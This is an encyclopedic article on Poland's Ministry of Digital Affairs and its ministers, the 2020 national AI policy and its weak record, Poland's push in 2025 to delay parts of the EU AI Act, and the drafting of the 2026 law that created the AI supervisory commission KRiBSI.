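# Poland's digital affairs ministers and its AI supervisory commission

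## The ministry before 2024 and the 2020 AI policy

Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) is responsible for the state's computer systems, telecommunications, cybersecurity and digital policy. It also writes national policy on artificial intelligence and represents Poland on AI in the European Union. Three politicians have led that work for most of the time since it began: Marek Zagórski, Janusz Cieszyński and, since 13 December 2023, Krzysztof Gawkowski. Under Gawkowski, the ministry designed a national AI supervisor, the Commission for AI Development and Safety (KRiBSI in Polish), which parliament created by a law of 3 July 2026.

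AI is a small part of Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's wide portfolio. Under Gawkowski, the ministry assigned research and innovation, legal affairs, strategy and digital transformation to one secretary of state (a deputy minister), telecommunications and data to a second, and cybersecurity and digital skills to a third.

Polish law assigns the work to whichever minister is "in charge of computerisation", so the portfolio can continue without a ministry of its own, as it did between 2020 and 2023. President Andrzej Duda had appointed Zagórski on 17 April 2018, by the decree *o zmianie w składzie Rady Ministrów* (2018). In October 2020 the government abolished the ministry and moved its staff into the Chancellery of the Prime Minister. The state audit office's *Wystąpienie pokontrolne* (Najwyższa Izba Kontroli, 2024) gives the exact dates, which show that the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, was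 also Minister of Digital Affairs for two and a half years.

| In charge | Formal office | Dates | Where the staff worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek Zagórski | Minister of Digital Affairs | 17 April 2018 to 6 October 2020 | Ministry |
| Mateusz Morawiecki | Prime Minister and Minister of Digital Affairs | 6 October 2020 to 5 April 2023 | Chancellery |
| Janusz Cieszyński | Minister of Digital Affairs | 6 April to 26 November 2023 | Chancellery; ministry from 1 May |
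| Marlena Maląg | Minister of Development and Technology | 27 November to 12 December 2023 | Ministry |
| Krzysztof Gawkowski | Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Digital Affairs | since 13 December 2023 | Ministry |

Morawiecki left the daily work to secretaries of state in the Chancellery, first Zagórski and then, from June 2021, Cieszyński. Cieszyński had come from the health ministry, where he ran computerisation of the health service from 2018 to 2020, according to Brandsit's *Wraca Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji*. He ran digital affairs for almost two years before he became minister. Maląg held the portfolio only in the two-week government that Morawiecki formed after the 2023 election.

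### The AI Act in brief

Much of the ministry's AI work since 2021 has concerned the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024). *Uzasadnienie* (2025), the Polish government's official case for an early version of the bill applying the law in Poland, called the AI Act the first comprehensive law on the AI sector in the EU's single market.

The Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few outright, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people in ways likely to harm them. The next category is high-risk uses, and TVP Info, the public broadcaster's news site, lists education, recruitment, migration management and critical infrastructure as examples. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. In most cases they do the assessment themselves,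 so TVP Info overstated the requirements when it reported that firms would need permits. Lighter duties cover uses like chatbots and deepfakes, where people must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. Most other uses carry few or no new obligations.

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules. Providers must document these models, and providers of the most capable ones must also test for and reduce serious risks.

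Supervision is divided in the same way. A Polish firm that sells software for ranking job applicants answers to a Polish authority, while the company that provides the underlying language model answers to the European Commission for that model. Article 70 requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems. These authorities must use their powers independently, impartially and without bias, and the state must give them enough money, equipment and qualified staff. The article does not prescribe who appoints their heads or how separate they must be from a minister, so each country had to decide this for itself.

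### How the government wrote its AI policy

Poland had an AI policy before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Working groups at the ministry drew up the first assumptions for a strategy in 2018, Zagórski's first year. On 26 February 2019 the ministers for digital affairs, entrepreneurship, science, and investment signed a memorandum setting up a joint drafting team of twelve. The team's consultation draft, *Polityka Rozwoju Sztucznej Inteligencji w Polsce na lata 2019* (Ciesielski, Flakiewicz and colleagues, 2019), was dated 20 August 2019 and covered the period to 2027.

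A year later the draft reached the Council of Ministers Committee for Digital Affairs (KRMC in Polish), which accepted it with changes. By then the finance ministry had withdrawn several objections and the science ministry had only minor comments on wording left. According to its minutes, the committee discussed a proposal for the task force that would steer the policy to coordinate a plan assigning the policy's tasks to specific bodies.

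The government adopted the policy as Resolution 196 on 28 December 2020, almost three months after the ministry that had drafted it ceased to exist. Morawiecki signed the resolution as prime minister and, as Minister of Digital Affairs, became responsible for carrying it out. The resolution, printed with Rada Ministrów's *Polityka dla rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce od roku 2020* (2020), required the minister to give the cabinet a progress report by 1 September each year, starting in 2021.

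Zagórski left little on record about AI itself. On taking office, he called digitalisation the prime minister's priority, praised it for bringing citizens closer to the state, and described the ministry as a coordinator, in remarks that the state research institute NASK published as *Marek Zagórski nowym ministrem cyfryzacji*. The AI policy is broadly consistent with those remarks, but it is a cabinet document to which many people contributed, so it is a poor guide to his own views.

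### What the policy set out to do

The official English text of the Council of Ministers' *Policy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Poland from 2020* (2020) is mainly an economic argument. Polish wages are low by the standards of rich countries, and the policy predicts that automation will eliminate that advantage because a factory with 500 workers would be able to make the same goods with five. It cites an estimate that existing technology could automate 49% of working time in Poland by 2030. It concludes that Poland must build AI as well as buy it, and supports its confidence that Poland can do so by citing school mathematics scores, the Poles who had worked on OpenAI and PyTorch, and the *Witcher* video games.

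The policy covers six areas: society, innovative companies, science, education, international cooperation and the public sector. Each has goals for 2023, 2027 and the years after. The short-term goals include identifying occupations at risk and retraining the people in them, and getting public bodies to buy more AI. Some of the long-term goals are closer to hopes, such as Poles ranking among the most cited authors in AI research. At least one goal, promoting Polish technology at the 2020 UN Internet Governance Forum in Katowice, was already out of date when the cabinet adopted the policy three days before the end of 2020.

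The funding chapter mostly lists programmes that already existed. The biggest, at about 2.5 billion złoty each, are an energy programme and a family of venture capital funds, both open to far more than AI. The programmes more closely related to AI are smaller: 840 million złoty for INFOSTRATEG, a research programme on machine learning problems, and 81 million for an academy under the digital affairs minister that trains AI and cybersecurity specialists.

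To coordinate the 2020 AI policy, each responsible minister was to send the minister in charge of computerisation a yearly plan with actions, goals, costs and funding sources. A task force at the digital committee, under the prime minister's plenipotentiary for GovTech (the government's programme for buying innovative technology), would review the plans and recommend priorities. The government also planned a contact point for EU funding and two observatories, one to study AI's effect on jobs and one to follow AI policy abroad.

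On ethics and safety, the 2020 AI policy took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and its principles from the EU's expert group on trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, transparency and accountability. The Polish additions were mostly tools. The government would fund research on AI ethics, develop methods for independent audits of AI systems, support risk assessment tools, and test a model version of the right to an explanation in the public sector. By 2027 it would have a "dynamic code of ethics" that took account of Article 30 of the constitution, on human dignity.

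The risks the policy discusses most are lost jobs, widening inequality, biased algorithms and disinformation. These were the usual concerns in 2020, before chatbots reached the public. The policy does not cover the state's own national security and defence activities, apart from assuming that civilian and military bodies will cooperate.

### Poland's line on the AI Act, 2021 to 2023

The European Commission adopted its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU (Rada Unii Europejskiej, *Wniosek dotyczący rozporządzenia Parlamentu Europejskiego i Rady*, 2021). The Polish government sent its draft position to parliament on 6 August, and a Senate committee took it up two months later (Senat RP, *Opinia Komisji Spraw Zagranicznych i Unii Europejskiej*, 2021). By then, Cieszyński was running digital affairs from the Chancellery.

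Poland's position on the AI Act built directly on the 2020 policy. In *Polskie stanowisko w sprawie AI Act*, Rząd RP fully backed common EU rules and repeated its domestic three-part test, under which an AI system should be at once lawful, ethical, and technically safe and robust throughout its life. In January 2024, Dariusz Standerski (2024), Gawkowski's deputy in the next government, told a member of parliament in a written answer that Poland had consistently supported bans on social scoring and on AI that manipulates people to get around their free will. He added that Poland had also wanted the rules to weigh benefits against risks proportionately and to favour innovation. Standerski belonged to the camp that had just replaced Morawiecki's and had no obvious reason to flatter it, so his answer is decent evidence that Poland's position was consistent, though it may also be stock language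 passed from one cabinet to the next.

These positions were easy to take, since the Commission's proposal had included both bans from the start. It is much less clear what Poland did on the hardest question of the final months, which was how tightly to regulate general-purpose models.

Cieszyński's work on AI is better documented than his opinions on it. According to Standerski, the government's working group on AI had 350 experts in 14 subgroups in 2022, who wrote reports and commented on draft laws. In the second half of 2023, the ministry merged the subgroups into a single pool of experts with a small programme council. When Standerski was writing, five weeks after the change of government, the ministry was also backing PLLuM, an open Polish large language model.

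Najwyższa Izba Kontroli audited another project from Cieszyński's months as minister, an app for election observers that was unrelated to AI. A January 2023 statute required the minister to provide the app, and in September the ministry signed a contract worth about 43 million złoty, running to late 2024. The auditors found that election committees had registered about 10,100 observers and deputies in 2023. These observers and deputies downloaded the app 772 times, and three of them used it to send in recordings.

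Little is documented about Cieszyński's own views on AI, either as minister or since then in opposition. The closest available evidence is the government's positions from 2021 to 2023, which are not personal statements.

### What came of the 2020 policy

In June 2024 the ministry sent the rest of the government a single report on the policy, covering 2020 to 2023. The date comes from a letter in which the culture ministry's Wyrobiec (2024) approved the draft. The report, *Projekt informacji o realizacji działań w ramach Polityki AI za lata 2020-2023*, is a short slide deck from the ministry's research and innovation department (Departament Badań i Innowacji). Its main claim is that the government had achieved 65 of 75 goals.

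| Area | Goals for 2023 | Goals for 2027 | Later goals | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Innovative companies | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Science | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Education | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| International cooperation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Public sector | 9 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 30 | 21 | 24 | 10 |

The table shows that this number is unreliable. Only 30 goals were due by 2023, so at least 35 of the 65 "achieved" ones were goals for 2027 or later. The department had no information on the other ten, and it marked no goal as missed. It seems to have counted a goal as achieved whenever some office had written something about it. The goal of Poles ranking among the most cited AI authors must have been counted as achieved, since it was not among the ten. One of the ten was a promise to protect citizens whose data researchers or companies use.

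The department did not believe the number either. Its closing slides describe the material as a collection of things that offices had done and had themselves judged to fit the policy. It was impossible to establish whether, or how far, the government had carried out the policy. The department wanted clear responsibility for each task, a coordinating team, staff, money, and a way to measure progress. The yearly ministerial plans were supposed to provide most of this, and in 2020 the digital committee had discussed assigning tasks to specific bodies. Some caution is warranted because Gawkowski's officials were judging their predecessors' work, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

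There seems to be no independent audit of the policy, but official reporting has continued. In September 2025 the digital committee accepted the task force's report for 2024 by circulating it for comments, without a meeting, according to a letter from Standerski (2025).

### The successor

Standerski had promised an updated policy for 2024. By June 2025, a draft covering the period to 2030 was open for comment. The industry chamber PIIT objected in *Uwagi do Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji do 2030 roku* (2025) that the draft lacked adequate means of implementation, measurable indicators, and any critical analysis of how the 2020 policy had gone.

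Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Uzasadnienie*, its later case for the draft, partly addresses this. The same minister would coordinate, but tables would list each measure's indicators and the body responsible for it, and the ministry would publish a progress report every March. The draft aims to have most key public services running on AI by 2030 and to place Poland in the top 10 to 20 of three international AI rankings by the same year. Funding is still the weak point, because the ministry states that the resolution has no direct effect on the state budget and points to funding that many institutions already hand out.

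The draft would repeal the 2020 policy, which was still in force on 15 April 2026, the date of the draft's impact assessment (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, *Ocena skutków regulacji*, 2026). In June the business group AI Chamber was still sending in comments, asking for tax relief for firms that adopt AI and a short operational plan that businesses could understand, according to Bankier.pl's *Przedsiębiorcy chcą „ulgi na adopcję AI”* (2026). That month the government adopted a separate, broader digitalisation strategy to 2035, according to Interia Biznes' *Przyjęto nową strategię cyfryzacji państwa*. By early December 2026 there was no sign that the cabinet had adopted the new AI policy, so the 2020 policy was apparently still in force.

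## Krzysztof Gawkowski, the 2025 Council presidency and the AI Act

Krzysztof Gawkowski is a politician of the Left (Lewica) and led its members in the Sejm from 2019 until he joined the government in December 2023. In 2018 the publisher Helion released his book on digital threats, *Cyberkolonializm*. As minister he has spoken most often about security, especially Russian cyberattacks and disinformation, and has left much of the detail of AI law to a deputy.

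That deputy is Dariusz Standerski, the secretary of state for research and innovation, legal affairs and strategy. He spoke for Poland when EU ministers discussed the AI Act in June 2025, and was still writing to the European Commission about AI at the end of that year. Most of the Polish statements on the AI Act from this period are his, so they are better evidence of the ministry's position than of Gawkowski's own views.

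### The Council presidency

Poland held the Council presidency from January to June 2025 and chose the motto "Security, Europe!" The country that holds the presidency chairs most meetings of EU ministers, sets their agendas and looks for compromises. It cannot propose laws, which is the Commission's job.

The digital programme matched the presidency's motto. In *Overview of Presidency events in the field of telecommunications and digital* (Council of the EU, 2025), Poland counted 23 events by 2 June, with six still to come. It listed its main concerns as cybersecurity, putting recent digital laws into practice, simplifying the rules, and international digital policy. At least eight of the 29 events were about cybersecurity. Three had AI in the title: two meetings of the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act, and a Warsaw workshop on 8 May about security standards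 for AI.

The Polish presidency had little AI legislation to work on, since the EU had adopted the AI Act the year before. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the other main AI bill, on liability for harm that AI causes, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

On cybersecurity, the presidency produced two texts. The first was the Warsaw Call, a declaration that ministers made at an informal meeting in Warsaw in March, where funding was one of the main subjects. IEU Monitoring (2025), a news service on EU affairs, cited an estimate by the EU's cybersecurity agency that about 62% of public institutions would have to spend more on security because of NIS2, a recent EU cybersecurity law. The ministers agreed that Europe needed a common financing policy and should set spending priorities, such as protecting critical infrastructure and building up national centres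 that respond to attacks, but the declaration itself provided no funds.

The second was the EU Blueprint for cyber crisis management, which ministers adopted in Luxembourg on 6 June. It sets out how member states and EU bodies should detect a large cyberattack, respond together and recover. The previous version dated from 2017. *The Council of the European Union has adopted a new Cybersecurity Blueprint* (Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium) lists Russia's war against Ukraine, more incidents, heavier dependence on digital systems and lessons from several large exercises as the changes since then. Ministers had called for a prompt revision in 2024, under the Belgian presidency, and Poland completed it. Gawkowski called the blueprint "an important priority of the Polish presidency", according to *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 June 2025* (Council of the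 EU, 2025).

At the same meeting, ministers approved conclusions on reliable communications networks. The conclusions mostly list possible measures, with an emphasis on satellites and undersea cables. The ministers also discussed using satellite links as a backup for ground networks but made no decision. The blueprint, the conclusions and the Warsaw Call are a respectable result for six months, but they are non-binding guidance and political commitments, which governments can ignore.

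Simplification made the least formal progress but turned out to matter most for AI. On 10 April the presidency held a round table in Brussels with industry associations and Commission officials on simplifying EU digital rules. *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the EU, 2025) lists the proposals the presidency had heard most often. The presidency presented the paper on 6 June under "any other business", the part of the agenda where ministers do not vote. Poland described the recommendations as broadly supported, but given who was at the round table, that support may have come largely from business.

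### The argument over delaying the AI Act

One idea in the presidency's paper was to postpone parts of the AI Act. The argument for postponement was that firms faced having to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems before the technical standards were ready. The rules are general, and the standards are supposed to turn them into specific tests and procedures. A firm that follows the official standards is legally presumed to have complied. The European standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards by the end of April 2025 but did not, and most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

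Poland proposed to "stop the clock" on parts of the AI Act and other digital laws where standards were missing. Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported the proposal on 3 June in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*, for the regulatory news service MLex. Poland wanted to give firms more time to comply and to reduce the burden on them, especially on small companies and providers of high-risk systems. The EU had already stopped the clock on some of its sustainability rules, and the Commission was considering the same for AI when Poland put the idea to all 27 governments.

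Standerski argued for a delay in the public session on 6 June, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at the session that she would not rule out postponing parts of the AI Act if the standards and guidance were late. Caitlin Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that member states had also backed the idea but would probably disagree over how far to go. The Czech government wanted a delay of at least two years.

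Standerski explained what he meant on 11 June, in an interview that Bertuzzi (2025) published as *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He opposed an unconditional pause and said the rules should be delayed only if the tools for complying with them were not ready. He included both the standards for high-risk systems and the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary guide to how providers can meet their duties under the Act. The code was running late, and those duties would begin on 2 August 2025.

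Standerski asked Bertuzzi how member states were supposed to implement the rules on general-purpose AI without the code. This is the weaker part of his case, since the Commission, not national authorities, supervises the providers of these models. There was no time to change the law before August, so Standerski suggested an informal understanding that the Commission would not take member states to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to implement rules already in effect.

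Poland itself stood to benefit from such an understanding. Member states also had to name their AI supervisors by 2 August 2025, and Poland did not pass the law creating KRiBSI until eleven months later. Standerski did not give this as a reason, and Poland was far from the only country running late.

Standerski himself raised the best objection to his plan, which is that it could give companies that dislike the rules a reason to work slowly. Industry experts do much of the work of writing the standards, and under the plan the rules could not start until the standards were finished. He described two extremes in the debate: people who thought a conditional date would mean the rules never applied, and people who thought a fixed delay of, say, six months would leave everyone in the same position six months later. He did not say how to avoid both problems, only that the discussion would have to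 be long.

He was clearer that he did not want to go back to 2020, when there was no AI Act. He thought the worst outcome would be 27 countries applying the Act in 27 ways. To prevent this, Poland wanted authorities from several countries to run regulatory sandboxes together and develop a shared understanding of what compliance means. He also wanted more money in the next EU budget for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

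The Commission resisted for most of the next five months. On 3 July nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies sent a letter asking for a two-year pause for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, which went well beyond the Polish proposal. The Commission was not open to a general grace period at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. It published the code of practice a week after the letter, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned, so Standerski's condition was narrowly met on this point.

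That left the high-risk rules. Digital rights groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed any delay because people whom high-risk systems assess for jobs, benefits or visas would have to wait longer for protection. The Commission's objection was more practical. Its director for data, Yvo Volman, told members of the European Parliament on 22 September that an overall moratorium was "not on the table" and that the Commission was concentrating on making the rules work, as Euronews reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Poland had never asked for an overall moratorium, and Volman's statement did not rule out a narrower delay.

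Denmark, which took over the presidency in July, kept the question open. In a paper dated 23 September, it confirmed that the high-risk standards were late and asked the other governments whether this could justify a pause. They were split, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. The Danish minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, favoured a pause. In Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, she made the Polish argument more bluntly, asking what the point was if companies could not comply without the standards.

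On 19 November 2025 the Commission gave way and proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. The high-risk rules would apply six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than fixed final dates. This was close to what Standerski had described in June, and the final dates addressed the fear that the rules would never start. The Council and the European Parliament then removed the requirement for the Commission's confirmation and kept the final dates. That gives firms certainty about timing, but if the standards are late again, firms will face a deadline without them, as they did in 2025.

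The two institutions reached their agreement in May 2026 under the presidency of Cyprus, whose deputy minister, Nicodemos Damianou, listed it among his main achievements in *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026* (Council of the EU, 2026). It set these dates:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date in the May 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | No change |
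| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, education and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Poland had no special role in the omnibus talks, which Denmark and then Cyprus chaired, and its influence on the final text is hard to determine. It had argued early for a similar outcome, alongside governments and companies that wanted to go further. The missing standards probably contributed more to the delay than any of them did.

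### Gawkowski on the risks of AI

Gawkowski's warnings about AI have mostly been about what people see online. In January 2025, four months before Poland's presidential election, he announced Election Umbrella, a programme to protect the campaign from cyberattacks and disinformation.

His best-known intervention came that July, after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced crude insults about Polish politicians, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk. On 9 July Gawkowski told the radio station RMF FM that freedom of speech belonged to people and not to artificial intelligence. He feared that algorithms were pushing hate speech to a new level and that ignoring it could do humanity serious harm. He then asked the European Commission to investigate X and, if it found a violation, to fine the company.

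The Commission would have to do this under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun, and its list of banned uses does not include insulting a prime minister. The Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok in January 2026, but the immediate cause was a later scandal over sexualised deepfakes of real people.

The ministry appealed to the Commission again in December 2025, when AI-generated videos on TikTok showed young women urging Poland to leave the EU. Standerski asked the Commission to open proceedings against TikTok, arguing that the videos threatened public order and the integrity of democratic processes. Between June and December 2025, the ministry thus asked Brussels for more time on the AI Act and, twice, for tougher enforcement against platforms. These positions are compatible because a firm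 that sells recruitment software may not know how to comply before the standards exist, while very large platforms already have a duty to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections and public debate.

Gawkowski has had more power to act on cyberattacks at home. On 3 December 2026 his ministry published a national plan for moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. According to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Giganci AI chcą lepszego szyfrowania* (2026), Gawkowski said the plan gave specific tasks to public offices and to the organisations in the national cybersecurity system.

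Recent AI discoveries about encryption made the plan more urgent but, despite the timing, are unlikely to have been the reason for it. That Monday, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its newest models had found potential weaknesses in some of the world's most advanced encryption, though none that endangered systems in use. The US National Security Agency then called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a serious threat to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Apple and others joined Anthropic in urging businesses to upgrade. Officials do not write a national plan in three days, and the EU had already asked member states, in a June 2025 roadmap, to begin the change by the end of 2026.

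Gawkowski's longest statement on AI is a book, *Niewidzialna rewolucja. Jak AI przejmuje świat* ("The Invisible Revolution: How AI Is Taking Over the World"), which Helion published on 12 November 2026. It covers the economy, the labour market, cybersecurity, public administration and the growing role of algorithms in decisions. He promoted it in a lighter tone than its alarming subtitle suggests. In a video quoted in Super Express' *Krzysztof Gawkowski napisał książkę o AI*, he said readers would learn "how artificial intelligence seduces us" in love, joy and everyday life.

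Some readers of the free extract accused Gawkowski of having had AI write the introduction, which is hard to prove. Others objected to the opening of a chapter on the age-old dream of creation, which Bogdan Stech quoted at length for Spider's Web in *Wicepremier napisał książkę o AI* (2026). Gawkowski writes there that AI grew out of an old human wish to make a better and more durable version of ourselves, and perhaps to escape death, rather than out of the deliberations of scientists or the inventions of twentieth-century science fiction writers. He describes the project as more "spiritual" than technological.

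Stech replied that AI came directly from mathematics, logic and scientific research. He pointed to Polish work, including Jan Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic, which allows for more than true and false, and Alfred Tarski's theory of meaning in formal languages. Stech is right about the history. Alan Turing asked in a 1950 paper whether machines could think, and researchers named the field in the mid-1950s. Gawkowski's claim is an odd mistake for the minister who oversees Poland's AI research policy. A generous reader could take him to mean only that the wish for artificial people is older than the science, which is true and mentioned in many histories of AI, but he wrote something stronger. He does not seem to have answered the criticism.

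There is also no sign that he responded to the warnings of September 2026, when researchers from Google and Anthropic said that AI could wipe out humanity and called for limits on it. In Poland, Geekweek Interia's *AI może zgotować koniec ludzkości* (2026) covered both the warnings and President Trump's dismissal of them as a hoax. Gawkowski's remark about the cost to humanity, made during the Grok affair, concerned hate speech. His requests to the European Commission have been about what people see on platforms, and neither he nor Standerski is known to have asked the EU for stricter rules on the most capable models.

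## How the law on AI systems was drafted and passed, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act applies directly in Poland, but no Polish authority could enforce it until parliament named one. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) later told members of parliament that it began work on a law in the second quarter of 2024. That April, it asked the public how AI should be supervised. A large majority of respondents wanted a new body, according to *Uzasadnienie*, the official justification of the bill that reached the Sejm two years later. The ministry published a first draft on 16 October 2024 and a second on 10 February 2025, and was still revising the text in September 2025.

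### Why the ministry chose a new body

Poland already had regulators for competition, telecommunications and personal data. The ministry ruled them out as AI supervisors because each had recently taken on large new duties under EU law and none had the staff that the AI Act requires, with expertise in AI, data processing, privacy, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and technical standards. Poland has few people with these skills, and the ministry feared that several regulators would compete for them while taxpayers paid for the same expertise several times.

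This is a good argument against dividing the work among many regulators, but a weaker one against giving it all to one existing regulator, which could have hired a single team. The ministry's main argument against that option was the one about workload.

In its impact assessment of 2 September 2025, Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs noted that Finland and Luxembourg planned to divide supervision among existing bodies. Spain had set up a new agency in 2023 with about €21 million in initial funding. The Polish ministry cited Spain as a precedent, although the Spanish agency answers to a government ministry.

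The same assessment has the most detailed estimate of what KRiBSI would cost:

| Year | Posts, excluding the chair and two deputies | Cost of KRiBSI and its office |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | up to 20 | 6.3 million złoty |
| 2026 | up to 50 | 20.3 million złoty |
| 2027 and after | up to 100 | 31.1 million złoty a year |

Most of the money was for pay. The ministry assumed an average of 15,000 złoty a month for staff and 30,000 for the chair, and said the staff rates matched the market for AI specialists. It estimated that the state would spend 448 million złoty under the law from 2025 to 2035. Adding up the yearly figures gives about 306 million of that for KRiBSI and its office. The rest includes the cost of appeals at a Warsaw court.

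The figure of 100 posts was little more than a guess. The ministry said it reflected real needs, but also that it could not yet analyse the workload or describe each employee's duties, because there was no similar office for comparison.

### How the drafts changed

Under the October 2024 draft, the prime minister would have picked KRiBSI's chair from candidates chosen by a qualifying committee. The chamber of commerce KIG, in its *Opinia do ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), asked for a guarantee that the committee's members would understand how AI systems work, and for a wider pool of candidates that included people from the humanities. By September 2025 the ministry had changed the draft so that the Sejm would choose the chair with the Senate's consent, as it does for the ombudsman and the head of the state audit office. This was probably the most important improvement,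 because KRiBSI can fine public bodies as well as companies, and a prime minister's appointee would have been supervising the prime minister's own administration.

The commission's seven voting members were the same in September 2025 and in the 2026 bill. They are the chair, two deputies, and one representative each from the competition office, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator. The bill added permanent non-voting observers from ministries and from public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

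Much else changed in those months, as a comparison of the September 2025 assessment with the 2026 justification shows.

| Subject | September 2025 | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A separate office | A new unit inside the ministry, answering to the chair |
| Money | Its own part of the state budget | The ministry's part of the budget, with yearly limits |
| Warnings to firms and access to the sandbox | The chair decides | KRiBSI decides as a body |
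| Complaints from the public | Can open a case, and end in a decision | KRiBSI considers them and may then open a case itself |
| Civilian intelligence agencies | Exempt, except in the AI Act's high-risk areas | Fully outside KRiBSI's remit |
| Serious incidents | Providers must report them to KRiBSI | No reporting procedure described |

The draft law still gave KRiBSI a separate office in September 2025, but the bill the government adopted on 31 March 2026 did not. The ministry gave no clear reason for the change. Saving money is a plausible one, since the bill also requires KRiBSI to cut or postpone tasks if its spending is at risk of exceeding the yearly limit.

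In the bill's justification, the ministry argues that the minister cannot supervise AI because the AI Act requires independence from the government administration, but the change puts the supervisor's staff, budget and premises in the minister's office. The bill includes some safeguards, since the staff report to KRiBSI's chair and KRiBSI cannot delegate decisions on infringements to them. However, the minister oversees the finances, and a supervisor that depends on a ministry for its budget has a reason to be cautious about challenging that ministry's projects.

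The change to complaints received less attention. Six months before the cabinet adopted the bill, the ministry had planned for every complaint to end in a decision that the parties could challenge in court. Under the 2026 bill, someone who believes a banned system has harmed them can alert KRiBSI but cannot make it open a case. TVP Info still presented the right to complain as one of the bill's main features when the cabinet adopted it.

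The intelligence agencies gained the most from the revisions. The prime minister, or the minister who coordinates the secret services, would check whether the agencies followed the AI Act. Incident reporting was probably removed because it belongs with the rules on high-risk systems, which the EU was then postponing. The ministry left most of those rules for a later law.

The bill offered firms binding individual opinions and gave small and medium-sized companies free use of the regulatory sandbox. The AI Act sets the maximum fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, so Poland could decide only how to impose and reduce them. A firm that reached a settlement with KRiBSI could have its fine cut by 20% to 70%, or by 30% to 90% if it had reported the violation itself. In exceptional cases KRiBSI could waive the fine. A firm without a settlement could have its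 fine cut by 10% to 50% if it complied with an earlier warning within three months of being fined, unless the violation had caused death or serious harm to health. As the bill stood in September 2025, any harm to health would have ruled out this reduction.

### Objections and the ministry's answers

The ministry held two consultations, one of 30 days in 2024 and one of 14 days in 2025. It wrote to dozens of organisations, including the digital rights group Panoptykon, and asked the ombudsman and the data protection authority for opinions.

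Some of the sharpest comments were about the law's name. The Polish computing society, PTI, pointed out in *Systemy sztucznej inteligencji* (2024) that the "law on AI systems" contained nothing about how AI works, and proposed naming it after the commission it created. In *Stanowisko do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* (2025), PIIT suggested "law on supervision of the AI market", because the February draft mentioned support for AI development only once and gave KRiBSI no tools for it. The critics had a point, since the AI Act already sets out firms' duties and the Polish law mostly covers who enforces them, but the ministry kept the name. By September the text did let the minister fund AI research, including at the state institute IDEAS.

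PIIT also wanted business, science and non-governmental organisations to name some of KRiBSI's members. The employers' group Konfederacja Lewiatan (2025) similarly asked for more varied expertise. The ministry gave outsiders no votes on KRiBSI, but business chambers, unions, universities, foundations and the ombudsman can nominate candidates for a Social Council for AI, an unpaid body of nine to fifteen people. KRiBSI chooses the council's members from these candidates and is not bound by the council's opinions. The council is the main, though limited, formal way for groups like Panoptykon to influence KRiBSI.

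Lewiatan wanted any outside specialists the chair invited to meetings to be experts in the formal legal sense, because the term "person with specialist knowledge" gave firms under investigation no procedural protection. The ministry was still using that term in September 2025.

The internet industry association IAB Polska objected most strongly to inspectors' access to customers' content stored in the cloud. Its *Uwagi do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* (2025) warned that this access could breach data protection rules and confidentiality agreements. The 2026 bill protects correspondence with lawyers and sends disputes over it to a court, but such correspondence is only a small part of what companies keep in the cloud. The argument continued in parliament.

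Trade unions wanted employers to assess how an AI system would affect pay, working conditions and equality before introducing it. They also wanted the right to review such systems regularly. In its replies on gov.pl, the ministry marked the point as "explained" and answered that the bill's purpose was to carry out existing obligations. It granted neither request, which was consistent with its approach of adding few new duties for firms.

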